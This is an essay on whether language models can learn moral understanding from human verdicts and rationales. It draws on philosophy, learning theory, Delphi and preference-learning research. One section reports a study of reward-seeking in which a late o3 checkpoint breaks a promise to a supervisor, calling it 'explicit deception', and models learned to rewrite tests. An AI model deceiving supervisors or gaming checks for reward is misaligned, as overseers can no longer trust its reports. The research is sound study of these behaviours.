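The conclusion is hard to reconcile with a model judging new kinds of cases correctly. Someone who can only defer is stuck when nobody has given a verdict, as Eleanor is when the question turns to fish. If a model correctly judges the case of the neighbour's curtains without having met one like it, it had no verdict on that case to defer to.

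One could answer that the system defers to a verdict it predicts. Ben might decide what to do by asking himself what his friend would say. To do this well in unfamiliar situations, though, he would have to notice much of what she notices and give it much the same weight. He would then have most of what Hills wants from him. But he would still copy his friend's mistakes, and he might change his mind as soon as he heard that she had changed hers.

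### Gudmunsen's Moral Decision Machine

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines a machine that does nothing but defer. In the distant future, engineers compile a database of human moral decisions from hundreds of years. Each "snapshot" records the physical facts of a situation and what the person in it did. In a new situation, the Moral Decision Machine gathers the same sort of facts, searches for a relevantly identical snapshot, and copies the person's action. In a hostage crisis, it finds a similar siege and does what that negotiator did. If the hostage-taker reacts differently this time, it searches again, so it may switch abruptly from negotiating patiently to planning to storm the building.

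Gudmunsen argues that this machine responds to moral reasons about as well as the average person, since moral reasons depend on the facts it matches. But it also defers, because it treats what the human did as definitive. The human never meant to instruct anyone, but Gudmunsen thinks that doesn't matter, since people can defer to a gesture or a demonstration. If this is right, a model can defer to annotators even though they aren't addressing it.

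Gudmunsen's objection to the machine's deference concerns autonomy. The machine is "morally blind" and has no better option than to defer, just as a blind person does well to rely on directions. Gudmunsen also thinks it has moral understanding, because it responds adequately to moral reasons. But the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that people who rely on moral testimony are inauthentic, because the beliefs they live by don't express who they are. If deference undermines autonomy in this way, the machine isn't responsible for what it does and so isn't a moral agent. Gudmunsen extends the argument to systems that learn from human feedback and, more tentatively, to language models, as a possible borderline case.

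The claim about understanding is doubtful. Gudmunsen says elsewhere that the machine may be unable to "express, identify or understand" the reasons for which it acts. Hills would take that as an admission that the machine doesn't understand, since she thinks a person who understands a verdict must be able to give the reason for it. The machine can give an explanation only if someone in the snapshot gave one.

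A bigger problem is what "relevantly identical" means. Gudmunsen says that a driver on the phone may sometimes count as a match for a distracted driver, and that the margin of error would need careful calibration. But suppose the machine has to judge Ann's evening with the curtains, and its database contains only the film and the crash. The curtains resemble the crash because she was helping someone, and they resemble the film because they could have waited. Choosing between these matches is the moral question, so either the engineers have already made the judgment in advance, or the machine has to make it without any snapshot that shows how.

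An ordinary language model computes a verdict from its parameters and doesn't search its training cases when it answers, although Gudmunsen describes language models as trawling through large databases for matches. Training must therefore somehow have determined which cases the model treats as alike. This makes the model less like the Moral Decision Machine than Gudmunsen suggests, but training may not have determined which cases are alike on moral grounds.

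### Tracking what is wrong and tracking approval

Semler suspects that training on preferences at best lets a model treat human preferences as reasons, not moral reasons in their own right. If a model trained this way avoids sexist text, it does so because people ranked such text low, and it would have produced such text if they had ranked it high. Semler compares the model to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He has a reason for his silence, but it isn't a moral one, and Semler thinks that all of ChatGPT's reasons are like his.

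Children also learn from praise and scolding. Semler answers that children later become able to reflect critically on moral principles, while systems trained by pattern recognition and human feedback don't seem able to. That judgement dates from January 2025 and rests on tests of models that are now old.

The point about rankings also proves less than it seems to. If Ben's parents had praised cruelty, he might have grown up cruel, but it doesn't follow that he is kind today for the sake of their praise. To find out, we would have to see what he does when he doesn't expect kindness to be praised. The man with the joke fails this test because he will tell it once the women have left. Semler's argument shows that different training would have produced a different model, but not what the model we have would do if it came to believe that its graders wanted something else.

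Seeking approval is also different from deferring. When Eleanor is sincere, she wants to know whether eating meat is wrong, and she uses her friend's opinion as evidence. The teenager who wants to fit in cares about the opinion itself. Both will order the same dinners as long as their friends are right and present. Similarly, it is hard to tell in training whether a model avoids wrong acts or avoids whatever the grader marks down, because both kinds of model get the same score wherever the grader marks correctly.

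### An experiment on beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and watched whether the models' behaviour changed. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour changes.

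The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of machine-written memos, news articles and papers from an invented world in which the grader had a particular preference. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so that the models would have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't just describe the preference in the prompt because a model might not believe the description, or might recognise the test and act accordingly. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

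The first attempt failed because the documents described only one authority's wishes. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from the documents that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style, it adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would surely endorse EU law. A model that learns what its grader wants might similarly infer that users want the same thing.

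The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader $G$ wants some behaviour $f$ and the developer $D$ wants the opposite, $\neg f$. Another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy does $f$, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The result is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the developer. For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a rate already close to 0 or 100% can't move much further. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the correct authority in nearly every comparison, although a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tasks.

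Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to saved copies, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They began with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts between two of the other authorities.

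Another of their tests is closer to Ann's case. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing a coding task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that insists on honesty, and the other set reversed the roles. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

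| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word. So it made the promise and used the tool anyway, which it described in its reasoning as "explicit deception".

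A model that kept promises because breaking them is wrong would have low numbers in both columns, and neither checkpoint does. The early one is less sensitive to the grader, but that doesn't make it more honest, since it broke its promise considerably more often before it had seen any documents. The researchers suspect that the documents reminded it of honesty in general. The late checkpoint doesn't look like a moral deferrer either. It has more in common with the man who tells his joke when the women have gone than with Eleanor, who relies on her friend to find out what is wrong. The model had already described its plan as deception and went ahead because it expected the grader to reward it.

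The result therefore gives Semler's worry better support than Semler could offer, but it isn't direct evidence about moral labels. The run trained o3 for capability, and graders of code typically check whether it passes its tests, which requires no moral judgment. The experiment shows that training on scores alone can make a model's honesty depend heavily on what it predicts the scorer will reward.

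The experiment was also a single run on one family of models, measured mostly on short programming tasks. A released model that has had safety training may behave differently. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers didn't compare the models broadly before and after. They had to adjust their recipe a good deal to get reliable results, so a small gap in another model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

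The evidence that the gap grew between checkpoints is stronger than the evidence for its size at any one checkpoint. If the documents made one authority more believable than the other, for example, that would have affected the early and late checkpoints alike. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether late checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, and found that this didn't adequately explain the change.

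They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a grader that could be fooled. Both had learned to pass by rewriting the tests. One, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, a version of Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. Moral labels could have a similar effect if annotators regularly preferred flattering answers to honest ones and the model could tell the difference, though this experiment didn't test that.

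## How much can be learned from verdicts alone?

The trainee who learns to read X-rays from her supervisor's verdicts also has other help. Removing that help and measuring how much she still learns would show what the verdicts themselves contribute.

### Counting the rules that fit

We can describe every case by four yes-or-no features: whether someone broke a promise, whether she had a good excuse, whether her friend came to harm, and whether the promise was in writing. That makes $2^4 = 16$ kinds of case. A rule here is any way of marking each of the 16 kinds "wrong" or "not wrong", so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ rules. Most are absurd, such as the one that marks a case "wrong" only when someone keeps a written promise.

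Suppose an annotator correctly labels ten of the 16 kinds. Each label halves the number of rules that fit, so $2^6 = 64$ remain. For any of the six unlabeled kinds, 32 of those rules give "wrong" and 32 give "not wrong". A learner with no preference among rules has therefore learned nothing about that kind, and the same would be true of the last kind even after 15 labels.

Now suppose someone correctly tells the learner, before it sees any labels, that only the first two features matter. Cases that are alike in promise and excuse must then get the same verdict, which leaves only four verdicts to find and $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. Four labels are enough to identify the rule if there is one for each combination of promise and excuse. Ten badly chosen labels might not be enough, because they could miss all four kinds of case in which someone breaks a promise without an excuse, and Ann's evening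 with the film would stay undecided.

Narrowing the possible rules from 65,536 to 16 saves twelve labels, and the saving grows with the number of features. With ten features there are 1,024 kinds of case, and a learner with no preference among rules needs a label for each. If only two features matter and the learner knows which, it still needs four labels.

An ordinary rationale is weaker than this. "Her friend was counting on her, and a film can wait" identifies what mattered in Ann's case, but leaves open whether a written promise would have been worse. To get from this rationale to 16 rules, the learner has to assume that the annotator mentioned everything relevant. The count also depends on someone having already done the hard part, which is deciding that a car crash is a "good excuse" and the neighbour's curtains are not.

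### When the reason is false or incomplete

Suppose the true rule is that breaking a promise is wrong unless there is a good excuse, but someone falsely tells the learner that only the promise and the writing matter. The 16 rules left don't include the true one. If the learner then sees one label for each combination of promise and writing, and nobody in those four cases has an excuse, the labels will still fit one of the remaining rules. The learner will conclude that breaking a promise is always wrong, and it will condemn Ann for stopping at the crash. It will be certain but wrong about four of the 16 kinds of case, whereas without the false reason it would only have been unsure about them.

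More labels could expose the mistake. If two people break written promises, one with an excuse and one without, they get different verdicts. A rule based only on whether there was a promise and whether it was written can't produce that difference, so the learner knows that either the reason or one of the labels is wrong, but not which.

Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, studies a formal version of this problem. The learner gives a verdict on each new case and cites an earlier case as its explanation, and a teacher corrects it by naming a feature that separates the two cases. For example, a learner might excuse the curtains by citing the crash, and the teacher would reply that someone at the crash was in danger. Sabato provides algorithms that still work when the teacher is wrong on some cases. However, one way of allowing for such mistakes gives no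 useful guarantee if the number of possible features is unlimited, as it may well be in ethics.

An incomplete reason is harder to avoid than a false one. If harm matters too, a learner that has heard only about promises and excuses will blame Ann for staying at home after the airline cancelled the flight, though this harmed no one. *Problems for Hard Moral Particularism* gives a harder case, in which you promise to pick up a friend and then find out that he is plotting a terrorist attack. None of the four features covers this, and even after adding a fifth for terrorism, we would need more. Moral particularists think that no such list can be completed, because whether something counts as a reason always depends on the context. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, their opponents answer that we just need better principles, such as "killing is wrong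 except in self-defence". If the particularists are right, "only these two features matter" is never strictly true, though it may be accurate enough for cases about lifts to the airport.

### Why learners generalise anyway

Real learners do much better than a coin toss on unlabelled cases because they prefer some rules to others. Suppose a learner assumes that at most two of the four features matter, without knowing which two. This assumption alone cuts the possible rules from 65,536 to 70: two that ignore every feature, eight that depend on one, and 60 that depend on exactly two. Learning which two features matter then cuts the number only from 70 to 16, so a stated reason helps much less when the learner already expects simple rules.

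But the rule a learner finds simplest may not be the one the teacher had in mind. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents in a virtual room to pick the odd one out among several objects. During training, the right object was unique in all three of colour, shape and texture, so three rules earned the same reward. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents that had learned from reward alone mostly went by colour, the easiest feature for them to learn. Other agents also had to predict short explanations that mentioned only one of the features, and in the test they went by that feature more than 85% of the time.

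The reward didn't favour texture over colour, but explanations that mentioned only texture were enough to make the agents choose by texture. They would presumably have worked just as well if texture had been the wrong answer. The agents didn't need explanations during the test, because learning to predict them had already changed how the agents represented the objects. This somewhat supports the idea that a rationale can improve verdicts even when it comes after the verdict in the training text. However, a program wrote the explanations and always identified the feature clearly, which crowd workers can't be expected to do.

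A language model also has preferences from pretraining, including moral ones. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes work by Schramowski and colleagues, who found a direction in the numbers that models such as GPT-3 use to represent phrases that lines up well with people's ratings of what is socially acceptable. When a model like this is given the verdict that Ann was wrong to stay in, it already has something like "letting people down" to attach the label to, so it doesn't have to choose among 65,536 rules.

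Models with different backgrounds can therefore learn different things from the same labels. In a later experiment, for example, such models developed different values from identical preferences about cheese.

### What a teacher's extra information is worth

Statisticians have a theory of learning from more than the correct answers. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, imagined a teacher who adds explanations, comments or comparisons to the training examples. They called these additions privileged information because the learner has them only during training. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, gives a medical example in which the learner must use a patient's current symptoms to predict the outcome of a treatment after a year. The training records also show how the symptoms developed over the first three months, which nobody can know about a new patient. A rationale is privileged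 in the same way if the model trains on it but must judge new cases without one.

*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) describes two ways such a teacher can speed up learning. The teacher can transfer knowledge directly or correct the learner's idea of which examples are similar. A learner needs the second kind of help with the curtains, which resemble both the crash and the film. But *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) sets out conditions that the extra information must satisfy for its method to learn much faster.

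*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to a language model. A single fixed rule computes each new token from all the tokens before it. After $T$ repetitions, the last token is the answer, and the generated tokens before it are the steps. The learner trains either on questions with answers or on questions with all the steps. Either way, it is tested only on the answer.

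How many examples it needs depends on how rich the set of candidate rules is. A common measure is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases to which the rules can assign every possible pattern of verdicts. For all 65,536 rules about promises it is 16, and for the 16 rules about promise and excuse it is 4. Leaving aside the terms for accuracy and confidence, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues proved that these numbers of examples are enough:

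| Set of candidate rules | Answers only | Steps shown |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ rules | $\log N$ | $\log N$ |
| VC dimension $d$ | $d \times T$ | $d \times \log T$ |

If there are only $N$ rules to choose from, seeing the steps doesn't improve the guarantee. The steps help when the set of rules is infinite and the reasoning is long. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, later showed that the number of examples needn't grow with $T$ when the learner sees the steps. When it sees only the answers, the number can grow at almost any rate from not at all to in proportion to $T$, depending on the rules. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the best possible number of examples for two-token alphabets by training several predictors on random resamples of the data and letting them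 vote on each token.

The difference in computation may matter more. A learner can have enough answers to determine the right rule and still have no practical way to find it. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues proved this, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for rules that add up weighted tokens and compare the total with a threshold. The same rules are easy to find when the learner can also see the steps. Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar in a 3D version of their odd-one-out game. Reward was in principle enough to learn from, but agents without explanations stayed near chance, while agents with them succeeded over 90% of the time.

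### Putting a number on a reason

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, offer a way to measure what the steps are worth. Take the true rule $h_\star$ and a rival $h$, and find how often they give both the same verdict and the same steps. The information that separates them is

$$I(h_\star, h) = -\log \Pr[\text{same verdict and same steps}].$$

Let $I(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest such value among all rivals that get more than a share $\varepsilon$ of verdicts wrong. If there are $N$ candidate rules, any rule that fits every training example will have an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of examples reaches

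$$m = \frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}.$$

Suppose that one rule excuses Ann in an emergency and its rival excuses her for helping anybody with anything. Their verdicts differ in only 1 case in 100, because people who stop to help have usually found someone in trouble. But their reasons differ whenever Ann stopped to help, which might be 30 cases in 100. With bare verdicts, $I$ is $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01. With reasons it is $-\log 0.7$, or about 0.36. If no other rival is harder to tell apart, then with 65,536 candidates and 95% confidence the formula gives about 1,400 bare verdicts or about 40 verdicts with reasons. These frequencies are invented, but they show that reasons can reduce the number of cases needed because rules that nearly always reach the same verdict may often do so for different reasons.

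Reasons that vary independently of the verdicts do not reduce the number of examples a learner needs, but one example is enough if its reason states the whole rule. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) finds a similar range for a learner that tries things and gets comments. Random text does not help this learner, and with only a score, it may have to try every possible sequence of steps. The problem becomes far easier when the comments point out the first mistake and how to correct it.

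Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty also prove that seeing the steps never hurts if some candidate rule reproduces all the verdicts and all the steps. Otherwise, it can hurt badly. They describe a learner whose candidates can match the verdicts perfectly but can't match any of the steps. If it looks for the best fit to both, every candidate looks equally bad, and it would do better to ignore the steps. A model could be in a similar position if its annotators reached sound verdicts but gave reasons unrelated to how they reached them.

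Reasons can also cause problems when they are all correct. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers several sources that always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps. For example, one annotator might explain everything by harm and another by duty, and each would be easy to learn from alone. If they cover different kinds of case, learning from both together can be computationally infeasible, again under cryptographic assumptions, even if the learner knows who wrote what, because it may be unable to work out whose style of reasoning a new case calls for. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to a learner that can ask each source for more examples. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a large set of good rationales from a hundred people is better than a smaller set from one.

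### How far the theorems apply to morality

In all of this work, each question has one correct answer. Hanneke and colleagues consider this natural for yes-or-no questions but note that a question may have several good answers when the output is longer. In ethics, even a yes-or-no question, such as the one about the journalist who lies to her worried parents, may lack an agreed answer.

The theory of Joshi, Vardi and colleagues also assumes that the steps produce the answer. An annotator who sees at once that Ann was wrong, and then fills in a box marked "reason", hasn't recorded any steps. The privileged-information approach doesn't need this assumption, because it treats the explanation as a hint about the case, however the annotator reached the verdict.

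A more serious limitation is that the guarantees hold only on average, for new cases drawn from the same mixture as the training cases. In the example with 1,400 verdicts, a learner allowed an error of 2% could adopt the rule that excuses any helping. It would be wrong about the curtains every time, but such cases are rare enough that its error rate would barely rise. Those are exactly the cases Hills expects someone who understands to get right. The theorems don't cover a learner that meets such cases much more often after training than during it.

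The account of when a reason helps does carry over. A reason helps most when it separates rules that a learner would need a very long time to tell apart using verdicts alone, and when the learner can fit the reasons and the verdicts together.

### Jack, Jill and the trained verdict

Two older experiments give some idea of what learners did with moral verdicts. The philosopher Marcello Guarini wanted to know whether a machine could judge moral cases without using moral principles, a possibility the particularist Jonathan Dancy had suggested. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), he trained small neural networks on cases of killing and letting die. Wallach (2007) reports in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that there were 22 training cases. Jack killing Jill counts as permissible in one case, where innocent lives are saved, but not in another,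 where Jack makes a lot of money.

The network classified 38 further cases fairly well. But it could become biased for or against one sex unless the training set matched Jack killing Jill with Jill killing Jack in the same circumstances and with the same verdict. Without the matching case, rules that used sex fitted the labels as well as rules that ignored it. Matched pairs can show through verdicts alone that a feature is irrelevant, but only if somebody thought to match that feature, so part of the moral knowledge is in the choice of cases.

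Wallach also reports that the network couldn't deduce a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts. Guarini concluded that classifying cases this way might be possible but reclassifying them was more problematic. People often change their minds about one case after comparing it with another, and it is hard to see how a learner would do that without some idea of what the two have in common.

### Delphi

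Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was a much bigger attempt. Its makers described it in a preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and later in a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They trained it on 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS. The judgements were made by crowd workers, most of them white, educated Americans. Delphi's answers were short but sometimes more specific than "wrong". For example, when asked about driving a friend to the airport without bringing your licence, it answered "it is irresponsible".

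On new examples from the same collection, Delphi agreed with the annotators 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, which had no training on the collection, agreed 79.5% of the time. Some of that gap probably reflects familiarity with how these annotators judged, since the older GPT-3 went from 60.2% to 82.8% once it had a few examples in its prompt. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000. That is too few to teach it morality from nothing, so most of what it needed must already have been in the model, which had gone through pretraining and then further training on common-sense questions.

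Including context in the training cases also helped. Jiang and colleagues compared a training set of bare acts, such as "speaking", with a mixture that included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture was a seventh of the size but gave higher accuracy, 89.7% against 87.1%. A learner that sees the same act get different verdicts in different settings can start to infer which details change the verdict. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing it to save a child as okay, and killing it to please a child as wrong.

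Delphi also made mistakes that no competent judge would make. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* repeats some examples that Delphi's makers had published. Delphi called torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but called doing so "if others don't see it" "okay". It said genocide was wrong, but "okay" if it created jobs. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes similar mistakes about how much to spend on Christmas presents for one's children. Delphi judged $15 reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and only $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to the website soon got racist and sexist answers too.

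A plausible explanation is that "if it creates jobs" usually appears with actions people approve of, and that annotators had labelled hardly any cases where it made no difference. Someone who understood why genocide is wrong would see that jobs are irrelevant. This problem didn't show up in Delphi's high score on ordinary cases because they seldom combine an atrocity with a benefit.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* defends the method. It attributes the failures to Delphi rather than to crowdsourcing, and argues that a model better at finding the morally relevant parts of a prompt could learn well from crowds. That may be right, and models have improved enormously since. But finding the relevant parts is much of what the verdicts were supposed to teach. If a better model can do this because of its pretraining, it didn't learn the skill from the verdicts.

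*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi's labels mix medical advice, religious rules and moral judgements. According to Delphi, it is "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, and Mormons shouldn't drink coffee. Jiang and colleagues mixed them on purpose, citing psychologists who doubt that moral and social norms can be cleanly separated. But "bad" covers both a rash and an act of cruelty, and a learner can't tell which kind of badness is meant unless the label comes with at least a brief reason.

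Jiang and colleagues concluded that learning from examples needs top-down constraints, because the model also learns the crowd's shared prejudices. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in people's judgements of particular cases, and he later argued that principles of justice and these judgements should correct each other.

### Recovering principles from preferences

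Verdicts may already contain the principles behind them, but an early attempt by Susan and Michael Anderson to derive a principle used more than verdicts. In their *Machine Ethics* project, they started with cases on which people generally agreed, identified the ethically relevant features and the corresponding duties, and then had a program derive a principle for balancing the duties. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* notes that their system GenEth was built with input from ethicists. The program therefore started from something like the four-feature description of promises, with the relevant features already identified.

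*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model only pairs of responses and the annotator's choice between them. For each pair, the model proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each predicts the choices across the dataset. The best ones form a short constitution. To check it, another model tries to reproduce choices using the constitution.

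In a first trial, the researchers made up 30 comparisons from three arbitrary principles, including a preference for cats over dogs and for lemon over raspberry ice cream. The method often recovered principles close to the originals. They also took human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset and reversed them all, so that a model's own preferences wouldn't help. With a constitution drawn from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices it hadn't seen, compared with 27% when it picked the response it judged best. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitution.

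Bare preferences evidently contain information about the principles behind them, and a capable model can put some of it into words. But 66% leaves a lot unexplained, and Findeis and colleagues call the result "lossy" and not unique. Different constitutions can fit the same choices, just as 64 rules fitted the ten labels. The model that proposes the principles also draws on what it knows about why people prefer things, so it is very different from the learner without preferences.

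By default, the method drops any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. That makes sense for summarising a dataset, but it could exclude important moral rules that rarely apply. A rule against helping a poisoner, for example, might be relevant to one in ten thousand comparisons. The method also recovers principles that predict the annotators' choices, whether or not those principles justify them. If annotators favour confident answers over true ones, as some studies have found, an accurate constitution will include "choose the more confident answer". Findeis and colleagues consider this useful because it can expose bias, but someone still has to decide which of the recovered principles justify the choices.

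### What would be the answer key?

Mathematics seems to offer a way around these problems. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model from early 2025, learned to write long step-by-step solutions through reinforcement learning that showed it no worked solutions. The training rewarded correct final answers, with a small extra reward for using the right format. As Joshi, Magen and colleagues point out, this kind of training still builds on what a model learned earlier, and pretraining text includes plenty of worked mathematics. But if rewarding right answers can bring out good reasoning in mathematics, perhaps rewarding right verdicts could do so in ethics.

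One difference is that a moral verdict is easier to get right by luck than a numerical answer. Bad reasoning will almost never arrive at 4,317, but it will choose correctly between "wrong" and "not wrong" half the time, and much more often in clear cases. Xavier, who told his family the truth because their worry never crossed his mind, would have got full marks. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore does much less to improve the reasoning behind them. Sets of related cases would help, since someone who has misunderstood why Ann was wrong is less likely to judge the film, the crash, the curtains and the cancelled flight all correctly.

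The other difference is that the answer keys used in ethics are mostly human opinion, whereas a mathematical answer is correct whatever the person marking it thinks. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models, and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. Rewarding a model for matching human judgements trains it to predict those judgements, including the mistaken ones.

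A crowd can be more reliable than its members. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of eleven people is independently right 70% of the time, a majority is right about 92% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* therefore supports relying on crowds for easy questions but not for trolley problems. The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently, which they don't if they share a prejudice. So the key is most trustworthy in easy cases like Ann's film, where a model is least likely to need it.

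A developer can check a model's consistency without an answer key. The model shouldn't change its verdict when the name Lauren is changed to Ruth, or when "in secret" is changed to "if others don't see it", and the developer could reward it for giving the same answer. This check would have caught Delphi's mistake about the cat. But a model that approved of torturing cats in every wording would also pass.

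## Can a reason be handed over without being taken on trust?

A stated reason can let a learner manage with hundreds fewer verdicts, but it comes from the same people as the verdicts. Suppose an annotator labels Ann's evening with the film "wrong, because she broke a promise". Someone who takes "wrong" on the annotator's word can take the reason on trust too, and so defer to the annotator on both.

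In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd discusses an example from Andreas Mogensen. Danielle's friend tells her that a war is unjust and explains why, and Danielle trusts her on both points. Mogensen thinks Danielle's dependence on her friend is no less problematic than it would have been without the explanation.

### Knowing why without understanding why

Suppose Ben accepts the annotator's reason and knows nothing else about promises. He can say why Ann was wrong to stay in with her film. But if he applies the same reason to other cases, he will also condemn her for stopping at the crash and for staying at home after the airline cancelled the flight. He will judge the case of the neighbour's curtains correctly, but only because he condemns every broken promise.

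A fuller reason would help Ben, such as "her friend was counting on her, and a film can wait". With that reason, he would no longer condemn Ann over the cancelled flight, but he would still have to notice that curtains can wait too. Peter, the man in Karen Jones's example who spots only crude sexism, has the same trouble. In the passage that Hills quotes, Peter can sometimes see why a subtler case is sexist once somebody explains it to him, but he is bad at telling whether the next case is sexist.

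In *Understanding and Testimony*, the philosopher Allan Hazlett doubts that this is a difference between knowing why and understanding why. He considers someone who learns that faulty wiring burned down a house but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Many philosophers say she knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why. Hazlett thinks she could just as naturally say that she doesn't *really* know why, or that in a sense she does understand. He thinks the usual argument relies on intuition for one half of the contrast and on a theory of knowledge for the other. His complaint about the words is fair, but Ben has the same trouble with the curtains whichever word we use.

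Sliwa would say that Ben just needs to know more. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, argues that this leads to an infinite regress. Sliwa requires Ben to tell apart the relevant possibilities, so he should consider whether promises are sacred, but not whether aliens have blue beards. Palmira thinks it can't be luck that he considers the right ones, so he must know something about the context. But on Sliwa's account that knowledge also consists in telling relevant possibilities apart, which requires knowledge of a further context, and so on.

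Sliwa could stop the regress by saying that Ben has a knack for spotting what is relevant, and that this knack is neither luck nor another piece of knowledge. A knack is an ability, so this would concede something to Hills, but perhaps not much, because Sliwa already describes the general capacity for moral understanding as an ability.

Palmira also suggests that claiming to understand, but not know, why Stalin was evil sounds contradictory because people ordinarily assume, perhaps mistakenly, that understanding why and knowing why are the same thing. This would explain the oddness, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is mistaken.

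### The Tortoise's notebook

Perhaps the annotator could help Ben by writing down the step he is missing. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a comic dialogue from 1895, gives a reason to doubt it. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid but won't accept the conclusion. With Ann in place of Euclid's triangle, the argument would be:

- (A) It is wrong to break a promise for the sake of something that could have waited.
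- (B) Ann broke a promise for the sake of something that could have waited.
- (Z) Ann did something wrong.

The Tortoise grants premises A and B and asks why it must grant the conclusion, Z. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write this in his notebook as a further premise, C, and accepts it, but still asks why it must grant Z. Achilles adds premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise accepts that as well. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

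The Tortoise accepts every premise but fails to draw the conclusion, and a sentence saying that the conclusion follows only gives it another premise. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle retold the story with a pupil in place of the Tortoise. The blog post *Ryle's Lewis Carroll Argument* (2012) quotes his diagnosis of the pupil: "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason."

Ryle concluded that competence in logic is a skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains his wider argument that people must also learn by practice to follow instructions, so citing more instructions only raises the same problem again. Besson, in *Knowing how to reason logically*, argues that Ryle's account of this skill is inadequate. If she is right, we need a better description of what the pupil lacks, but giving the pupil more premises still won't supply what is missing.

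Ben is unlikely to be as obtuse as the Tortoise. He will probably get stuck earlier, at B, where he has to judge whether the curtains could have waited. The annotator could add a rule that something can wait if nobody is much worse off for the delay, but Ben would then have to judge whether the neighbour is much worse off for a night without curtains.

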